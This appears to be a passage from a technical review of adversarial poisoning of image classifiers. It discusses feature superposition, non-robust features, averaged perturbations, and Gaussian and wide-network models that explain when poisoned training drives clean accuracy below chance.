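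A clean image of any of these animals gets its highest score for the right class. But the frog direction points towards "cat" and away from "dog", so adding a little of it to a dog image raises the cat score and lowers the dog score.

Stevinson and colleagues prove that in a linear network, the best perturbation of a given length changes each feature in proportion to how far its direction points from the original class towards the target. For an attack from dog to cat, the proportions are 1 for cat, −1 for dog and 1.41 for frog. The table shows the effect of this perturbation at length 0.5.

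| | Cat, dog and frog evidence in the image | The layer's two numbers | Cat, dog and frog scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1) | 0, 1, −0.71 |
| Perturbed dog | 0.25, 0.75, 0.35 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The perturbed image still contains three times as much dog evidence as cat evidence, but the two scores are equal, and any further push makes the network classify it as a cat. If frogs had a dimension of their own, the perturbation would need a length of 0.71 and would have to make the cat and dog evidence equal. In Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic task, 1,000 attacks on a network with one dimension per class likewise produced no adversarial examples. When they represented 6 to 90 classes in a third as many dimensions, the perturbations PGD found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, where 1 means identical directions.

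### Whether a new victim would learn the interference

The frog part of the perturbation works only because of how the attacked network arranges its features. A second network that stores frogs in the opposite direction, (−0.71, 0.71), would also classify clean images of all three animals correctly. The same perturbation would have no effect on it, because the frog part would exactly cancel the other two.

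Because the victim trains on the perturbed images, it can learn to detect the perturbation pattern even if its features start out arranged differently, as long as the pattern predicts the label. Whether it then misclassifies clean cats depends on whether they change its activations in the same direction as the perturbation does. In the first arrangement they do, so the victim learns to associate the cat direction with the label "dog". If the victim instead represents frogs separately, only the smaller cat part of the perturbation matches clean cats, and the frog part acts more like an arbitrary code for the label.

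Interference can therefore explain the reversed errors if the crafting model and the victim arrange their features similarly. Stevinson and colleagues found that whether they do depends on the data. They trained pairs of small networks from different starting points to sort inputs into seven classes using two dimensions. When evidence for each class appeared independently, attacks on one network fooled the other 5% of the time. The rate rose to 33% when evidence appeared in pairs of classes, and to 98% when a circular pattern determined which classes tended to appear together.

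Networks trained on natural images seem to meet this condition fairly well. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and measured the overlaps between the class directions in the last layer. The overlaps from separate training runs had a correlation of 0.99 with two dimensions and 0.80 with ten. They didn't test whether a victim trained on the perturbations would learn the same overlaps.

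It is less clear how much interference contributes to attacks on ordinary classifiers. In the same transformers, the overlaps predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes other than its source and target, but the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 with two dimensions and only 0.16 with ten. An ordinary ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions before its last layer, although strong regularisation can make a network use far fewer. Interference between whole classes may therefore contribute little to the usual poisons, but finer features in earlier layers could still interfere. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

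Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used sparse autoencoders to study these finer features in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder expresses a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average, images attacked with PGD activated 351, and images attacked with the one-step fast gradient sign method activated 128. Fowl and colleagues likewise found PGD a strong poison and the one-step attack a weak one. The comparison is suggestive, but counting active features doesn't show which classes they belong to, and an autoencoder fitted to clean images may need more features to describe unusual ones.

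Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling results by proposing that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. They don't test this theoretical explanation by training new networks on the perturbations. Their proposal makes the main explanations harder to separate. Stevinson and colleagues expect perturbations that exploit interference to leave the manifold, because natural images don't combine features in this way, so a perturbation could consist of real features in an unnatural combination.

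### Non-robust features as parts of visible ones

Researchers have also asked whether non-robust features are separate from what people see. Springer and colleagues distinguish statistical quirks of a dataset, unrelated to the visible object, from small parts of robust features, such as the texture of a dog's nose. In their test on images rebuilt from a robust network's features, networks trained with random targets scored 21.4% to 23.4% on CIFAR-10, higher than those trained with fixed targets. Robust feature leakage could explain some of the difference.

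They also tested how much networks share features. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test images to contain only the features that one network uses, then showed them to a separately trained standard network. It classified 58.3% correctly when the features came from another standard network, and 79.9% when they came from a network adversarially trained with a very small perturbation budget (a length of 1/16). With a budget of 1, the score fell to 56.3%. Slightly robust networks therefore seem to rely more on features that other networks also use.

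This fits their finding that attacks crafted on robust networks transfer better. The gain was largest for targeted attacks crafted on slightly robust networks, whereas those crafted on standard networks rarely transferred. Class-targeted poison might therefore be stronger when crafted on a slightly robust network than on a standard or fully robust one.

The weak transfer from standard networks is compatible with poisons that work across architectures. A perturbation has to produce a strong response immediately to fool a finished network, but a network trained on poisons can learn to respond strongly to a faint pattern because the pattern appears throughout training.

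*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* gives another sign that robust and non-robust features are hard to separate. It trained a network in the ordinary way on images rebuilt from a robust network's features. Under attack at 8/255, this network classified 2.0% of images correctly, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. More than 90% of the successful attacks also changed the outputs of other networks trained in the same way. The network had apparently learned non-robust features from images meant to contain only robust ones, as one would expect if robust features have fragile parts that predict the class by themselves.

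### Perturbations that people can recognise

A perturbation from a single network usually looks like noise. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, averaged many perturbations of the same image to bring out what they had in common. They took 200 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, made ten slightly noisy copies of each, and attacked every copy using each of 270 source networks, which gave 2,700 perturbations per photograph.

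For untargeted attacks, the averaged perturbation looked like a negative of the original object. Menn and colleagues reversed its sign and asked twelve people to name the class from the perturbation alone. They were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG16, which wasn't among the source networks, recognised 56.0% of the averaged perturbations but only 5.5% of those from a single network.

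The averaged perturbations were also strong attacks. They changed each pixel value by 0.02 (about 5/255) and lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. Random noise of the same size left it at 81.8%.

Menn and colleagues use "masking" for the weakening of the original object and "generation" for the addition of features from another class. Generation was visible in some targeted attacks. When the attack pushed a Siamese cat towards "tiger", the averaged perturbation turned its fur and blue eyes orange and strengthened its stripes. Similar results were hard to get for very different classes, such as cat and car, perhaps because networks can add car features in many ways that cancel out in the average. A follow-up, *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), reports both effects again and uses pixel-level outlines to separate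 the recognisable parts from the rest of the perturbation.

Averaging shows that perturbations from different networks share recognisable content, but it does not show how much of a single network's perturbation that content makes up. Poisons are normally crafted with one model, so most of what their perturbations contain could still be something else.

Masking could also push accuracy below chance without adding features of another class. As with the poison built from a linear model, a victim may learn to associate weak dog features with the label "dog" and so be less likely to predict "dog" for clean dogs. This could explain part of the harm from untargeted poisons. But masking doesn't explain why victims of class-targeted poisons classify clean frogs as cats, or how a network learned to recognise cats from perturbed aeroplanes. Both results require the perturbations to add something that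 clean images of the target class also contain, even if people can't see it.

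## Mathematical models of the collapse

Adding another class's features doesn't by itself push accuracy below chance, because the visible object is still paired with the correct label. A model small enough to solve by hand shows how strong the added features must be to do so, and what the other two explanations predict in the same setting.

### A worked example with two classes

Suppose there are two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, so that chance is 50%. Each image consists of three coordinates, each equal to a mean plus independent Gaussian noise with variance one. On clean images, the first coordinate, a robust feature, has mean y. The second, a non-robust feature, has mean 2y, and the third has mean zero for both classes.

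The classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and predicts the class from its sign. The weights are proportional to the differences between the class means in the training set, which is the best choice for this kind of noise.

After clean training, the weights are (1, 2, 0). On a clean image, the total has mean 1·y + 2·2y = 5y and variance 1² + 2² = 5. The accuracy is therefore Φ(5/√5) = Φ(√5), or about 98.7%, where Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance one falls below t.

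The second coordinate is easy to reverse if it sums many weak measurements. For example, if 400 measurements each have mean 0.1y and unit noise, their sum divided by 20 has mean 2y and variance one. Changing each measurement by 0.2 moves the scaled sum by 4, enough to turn 2y into −2y. The robust coordinate is a single measurement, so the same perturbation moves it by only 0.2, a shift the example ignores.

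Each explanation corresponds to a different change in the training images, with the labels left correct:

- **Wrong-class features.** The attack moves the second mean from 2y to −2y, so the weights become (1, −2, 0). On clean images the total has mean y − 4y = −3y, and accuracy is Φ(−3/√5), about 9%.
- **Displacement unrelated to class.** The attack adds the same amount to the third coordinate of every image. The class means still don't differ there, so the coordinate gets no weight and accuracy stays at 98.7%, however large the shift.
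- **Shortcut.** The third coordinate has mean s·y in the training images and zero on clean ones. The weights become (1, 2, s). On clean images the third coordinate adds only noise, so the total has mean 5y and variance 5 + s², and accuracy is Φ(5/√(5 + s²)).

| Change to the training images | Weights | Accuracy on the training images (%) | Accuracy on clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2, 0) | 98.7 | 98.7 |
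| Wrong-class features | (1, −2, 0) | 98.7 | 9.0 |
| Displacement of any size | (1, 2, 0) | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Shortcut, s = 4 | (1, 2, 4) | over 99.9 | 86.2 |
| Shortcut, s = 40 | (1, 2, 40) | over 99.9 | 55.0 |

A shift of 4 doesn't change accuracy if it is a displacement, but lowers it by about 12 points if it is a shortcut and by about 90 points if it is a wrong-class feature. A shortcut can bring accuracy arbitrarily close to 50% but never below it, because 5/√(5 + s²) is always positive.

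The example also reproduces the relabelling result. If each image in the wrong-class case gets the attack's target class as its label, every weight changes sign, and clean accuracy rises from 9% to 91%.

### The condition for falling below chance

Let the robust coordinate have mean a·y. Let the non-robust one have mean b·y on clean images and −c·y in the poisoned set. The weights are then (a, −c), and clean accuracy is

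Φ( (a² − bc) / √(a² + c²) ),

which is below 50% exactly when

bc > a².

Here b is the strength of the non-robust pattern in clean images, and c is how strongly the poisoned set links that pattern to the wrong label. If b is zero, the pattern is only a shortcut in the training data, because clean images don't contain it. If c is zero, the attack has erased the pattern without reversing it. Accuracy stays above chance in both cases.

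With a = 1 and b = 2, the condition is c > 0.5, so the attack must shift the second mean by more than 2.5. Accuracy falls steeply around that point, from 98.3% for a shift of 1 to 84.1% for 2, 50% for 2.5, 24.0% for 3 and 9.0% for 4. It approaches Φ(−2), about 2.3%, for larger shifts. A moderately weaker attack on the same feature can therefore leave the victim well above chance, as Fowl and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 when they used a smaller budget or fewer steps.

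If the clean class means are ±μ and the training class means are ±μ̂, accuracy on clean images is Φ(μ·μ̂/‖μ̂‖), where ‖μ̂‖ is the length of μ̂. Accuracy falls below 50% when μ·μ̂ is negative, which means the attack has reversed the classes along the direction in which clean images differ. Shifts perpendicular to μ can't change the sign of μ·μ̂, however large they are.

The same condition determines whether the reversed errors occur when there are ten classes. Suppose each class has its own robust pattern of strength a and non-robust pattern of strength b, and the attack replaces the cats' non-robust pattern with the frogs', at strength c. If a classifier scores an image by its similarity to each training class's mean, a clean frog scores a² on average for "frog" and bc for "cat". "Cat" has the higher average score when bc exceeds a².

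### What the example leaves out

A deep network learns its own features, so nobody can determine a, b and c from a set of photographs. The condition explains how accuracy can fall below chance but doesn't predict a figure such as 6.25%.

The example also understates the harm shortcuts do. Its classifier keeps its full weights on the first two coordinates, and the shortcut lowers accuracy only by adding noise. If clean images had no noise in the third coordinate, accuracy would stay at 98.7%. A deep network, by contrast, may learn little about the visible object.

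Displacement is harmless partly because the classifier is linear. A deep network might respond to the third coordinate even though doing so didn't help it classify the training images. Suppose the classifier gives that coordinate a weight of 1 and training has shifted every image by 10. Its threshold is set for the shifted images, so it puts nearly all clean images in one class and scores about 51%. Any other weight or shift also leaves it above 50%, because the error moves the scores of both classes in the same direction.

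A curved boundary can do worse if the shift depends on the class. This is the case in the dimpled manifold model, where a linear classifier would learn only a shortcut. The Gaussian example therefore can't rule out an off-manifold explanation for deep networks.

### Tao and colleagues' Gaussian mixture

In 2021, Tao and colleagues published a model of this kind alongside their experiments. It has one robust coordinate with mean y and d non-robust coordinates with mean ηy, where η is at most 1/3. The noise in each coordinate has variance σ². The attacker can change each coordinate by up to 2η, which is enough to reverse the sign of a non-robust coordinate's mean but not to make that mean larger than the robust coordinate's.

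They compared two poisons with correct labels. One reverses the non-robust means to −ηy, and the other strengthens them to 3ηy. The learner is the best possible classifier for the poisoned distribution, which amounts to assuming unlimited training data. Their theorem states that both poisons increase the error on clean images, and that the reversed features always do more harm. Tao and colleagues prove this by calculating the error of each classifier, which gives these clean accuracies:

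- Clean training: Φ( √(1 + dη²) / σ )
- Strengthened features: Φ( (1 + 3dη²) / (σ√(1 + 9dη²)) )
- Reversed features: Φ( (1 − dη²) / (σ√(1 + dη²)) )

The worked example is the last case with σ = 1 and dη² = 4. The theorem only ranks the three classifiers, but the formula shows that reversed features bring accuracy below 50% when dη² exceeds 1. Many weak features can thus outweigh one strong feature. The paper's illustration uses η = 0.01, σ = 1 and up to 10,000 weak features. Accuracy is exactly 50% with 10,000 weak features and would be 9% with 40,000.

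In a later paper on ordinary adversarial attacks, *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues show that the same threshold applies to a classifier trained on clean data, which scores below 50% on attacked images when d is at least 1/η². The thresholds match because training on reversed features and testing on clean images involves the same two sets of means as training on clean images and testing on reversed ones. In this mathematical model, the crafting model's accuracy on perturbed images therefore equals the victim's accuracy on clean images.

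The model fits strengthened features less well. Its formulas imply that they lower accuracy by at most about 3.5 points, whatever the values of η, d and σ, but Tao and colleagues' hypocritical perturbations lowered it by 33 points on CIFAR-10. The model correctly predicts that this poison is the milder of the two, but it doesn't account for most of the damage.

### The bound behind adversarial training

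A second theorem explains why adversarial training should work against any poison within the budget. Suppose the attacker has changed an image x to x + δ, with δ within the budget. The defender looks for the further perturbation δ′ that raises the loss most. One option within the same budget is δ′ = −δ, which restores the clean image, so

L(θ, x, y) ≤ maximum over δ′ of L(θ, x + δ + δ′, y).

Averaging over all images shows that the loss on clean images can't exceed the adversarial loss on poisoned ones. Tao and colleagues state this for whole distributions, using the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Two distributions are within ε of each other if their images can be paired, each with one of the same label, so that no pair is more than ε apart.

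The theorem assumes correct labels and a defense budget at least as large as the attacker's. It makes no assumption about the network or the content of the perturbations. It guarantees high clean accuracy only if training achieves a low adversarial loss and the loss stays low on new images. Tao and colleagues leave analysis of the second condition to future work.

A third theorem covers adversarial training in the Gaussian model. When the poison reverses the features and the defender has budget 2η, a non-robust coordinate has mean −ηy in the training images, and the defender's perturbations can move it to +ηy. Weight of either sign on such a coordinate can therefore hurt in the worst case, so the best linear classifier uses only the robust coordinate. Its clean accuracy is Φ(1/σ), regardless of the number of non-robust features. In the worked example, adversarial training raises accuracy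 from 9% to 84%. When the poison strengthens the features instead, the defender still gives the non-robust coordinates some weight, but less than ordinary training would.

The guarantee covers accuracy on clean images but not resistance to later attacks. In the later paper, Tao and colleagues prove that if an attacker strengthens every feature by ε, adversarial training with budget ε produces the same fragile classifier as ordinary training on clean data. A budget of 2ε is always enough, because an attacked test image lies within 2ε of its poisoned copy. They confirmed the weakness on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 adversarially trained at 8/255. Strengthened features raised its clean accuracy from 82.17% to 88.07% but lowered its accuracy under a strong attack from 46.99% to 35.44%. Fowl and colleagues' poisons left accuracy under the same attack almost unchanged, at 46.13%.

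### Why a gradient contains class features

The Gaussian models assume that an attack moves images along the difference between the classes. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) derives this for a small neural network with one trainable hidden layer and fixed output weights. The network trains for unlimited time on N images x₁ to x_N from two classes. The main assumption is that the images are nearly perpendicular, meaning that the dot product xₙ·xₖ of any two different images is close to zero.

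An earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues shows that such a network has a linear decision boundary. It classifies a new image z by the sign of q·z, where

q = λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λ_N y_N x_N

and every λₙ is positive. The vector q is a weighted sum of the images in one class minus a weighted sum of those in the other. An attack on the boundary with target label tₙ and maximum length ε adds the perturbation

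δₙ = ε tₙ q/‖q‖.

The perturbation is a sum of training images, though it may look like noise. The network recognises clean images of the target class by this same pattern, so they contain it too.

The main theorem concerns a second network, trained on the perturbed images with the target labels. It classifies z by the sign of

(sum of λ′ₙtₙ xₙ·z) / (sum of λ′ₙ) + ε (q·z)/‖q‖,

where the λ′ₙ are the second network's own positive weights. The first term comes from the visible images, whose labels look wrong, and the second comes from the perturbations. The sign of the second term is always the first network's answer. The proof applies Frei and colleagues' formula again, this time to the perturbed images, and separates each one into its original and its perturbation.

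If the targets are random, the contributions to the first term largely cancel. For a test image that resembles all the training images slightly, the first term grows no faster than d/N, where d is now the number of pixel values, while the second grows like d/√N. With enough images and pixels, the two networks agree with at least 99.99% probability. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

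Kumano and colleagues prove a stronger result for perturbations added to random noise, which contains no visible object. Under similar conditions, the second network agrees with the first on any given input with high probability, and it can classify all the original training images without having seen any of them. On artificial data with 10,000 dimensions and 10,000 noise images, its accuracy was 99%. Results on real datasets were much weaker. Deep networks trained on noise with length-limited perturbations scored 27.9% on MNIST and 10.2% on CIFAR-10, the latter about the same as guessing. Networks trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs scored 77.1% with random targets and 42.8% with fixed ones. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise and photographs are too different for what a network learns from one to apply to the other.

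The assumptions are far from practice in other ways too. Photographs are not nearly perpendicular to one another, and keeping the perturbed images perpendicular requires a perturbation budget proportional to √(d/N). Quadrupling the training set would halve this budget, whereas budgets used in practice grow with √d and don't depend on N.

### Wide networks and arbitrary data

The sequel, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), drops most of these restrictions. Its results hold for any data, perturbation budget and training time, with perturbations from a single ordinary gradient step, but they require a very wide hidden layer. For the simplest loss function, the number of hidden units must exceed d²(T₁ + T₂)², up to constants and logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension and T₁ and T₂ are the two networks' training times.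 For CIFAR-10 images, d² alone is about 9.4 million. But in the paper's experiments with 100-dimensional Gaussian data, about 100 hidden units were enough.

The proof relies on lazy training, a regime in which each weight of a very wide network moves so little that almost every hidden unit stays active for the same images as at the start. The network's gradient at image xₙ is then easy to calculate. With the simplest loss, the perturbation points, apart from its sign, along

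(T₁/N) · (sum over k of yₖ K(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ) + ξₙ.

With the common ReLU activation, K(xₙ, xₖ) is the probability that a randomly initialised hidden unit is active for both images, so similar images contribute more to the sum. The remainder ξₙ comes mainly from the network's random starting weights, so it is specific to that network, much like the adversarial bugs described earlier. The sum can grow with training time and with √d while the remainder stays roughly constant, so shared content can dominate in a well-trained network with many inputs.

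A further theorem gives conditions under which a network trained on the perturbed images, with random targets as labels, agrees with the original one on a new image z. It uses two sums that approximate the two networks' outputs:

f̂(z) = (1/N) · sum over n of yₙ K(xₙ, z) xₙ·z

ĝ(z) = (1/N²) · sum over n of K(xₙ + δₙ, z) · (sum over k of yₖ K(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ·z)

The networks agree with high probability if both sums are far from zero and have the same sign. Much of this result depends on the signs being equal, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The signs are equal when z relates to the two classes consistently, for example when its products with most images of one class are positive and its products with most images of the other are negative. Adding input dimensions always makes it easier for the sums to be far from zero, but a larger budget, more images or longer training helps only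 up to a point.

### From target labels to correct labels

These theorems mainly concern random targets used as labels, whereas a poisoned set keeps the correct labels. With two classes, the case that corresponds to a poisoned set is an attack that always aims at the opposite class. Kumano and colleagues treat this case in an appendix to their first paper, where they also assume that each image splits into a robust and a non-robust part and that ordinary networks use only the non-robust part. They conclude that a network trained on the target labels agrees with the original network. By the renaming rule, a network trained on the correct labels would then disagree with the original, which is the collapse.

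A simplified version of the lazy-training argument shows how large the perturbation has to be. Treat K as a constant, which makes the network linear, and let m be the average of yₙxₙ over the training set. If the classes are equally large, m is half the difference between their means. The clean network answers with the sign of m·z. The attack adds −εyₙm/‖m‖ to each image, so a victim trained on the correct labels answers with the sign of

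(1 − ε/‖m‖) · m·z.

The classifier's answers reverse once ε exceeds ‖m‖, when the attack has pushed the class means past each other. This is the same as the Gaussian condition for an attack that moves images straight along the class difference.

Frei and colleagues' theorem also implies an exact collapse in one case of a network with a hidden layer. Suppose all N training images are exactly perpendicular to one another and have length R, so that ‖m‖ = R/√N. An attack of length 2R/√N then reflects every training image across the clean network's boundary. The reflected images are still perpendicular, so the theorem applies to them too. The victim therefore has the same boundary as the clean network but gives the opposite answer to every image.

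Deep networks on photographs don't follow this model closely. In Kumano and colleagues' theorems, a shallow network learns from perturbations crafted on another shallow network, but in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, adversarial poisons hardly affected the two-layer network. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge in their sequel that their framework covers only low-level features (sums of the training images), whereas attacks on deep networks probably exploit more abstract ones.
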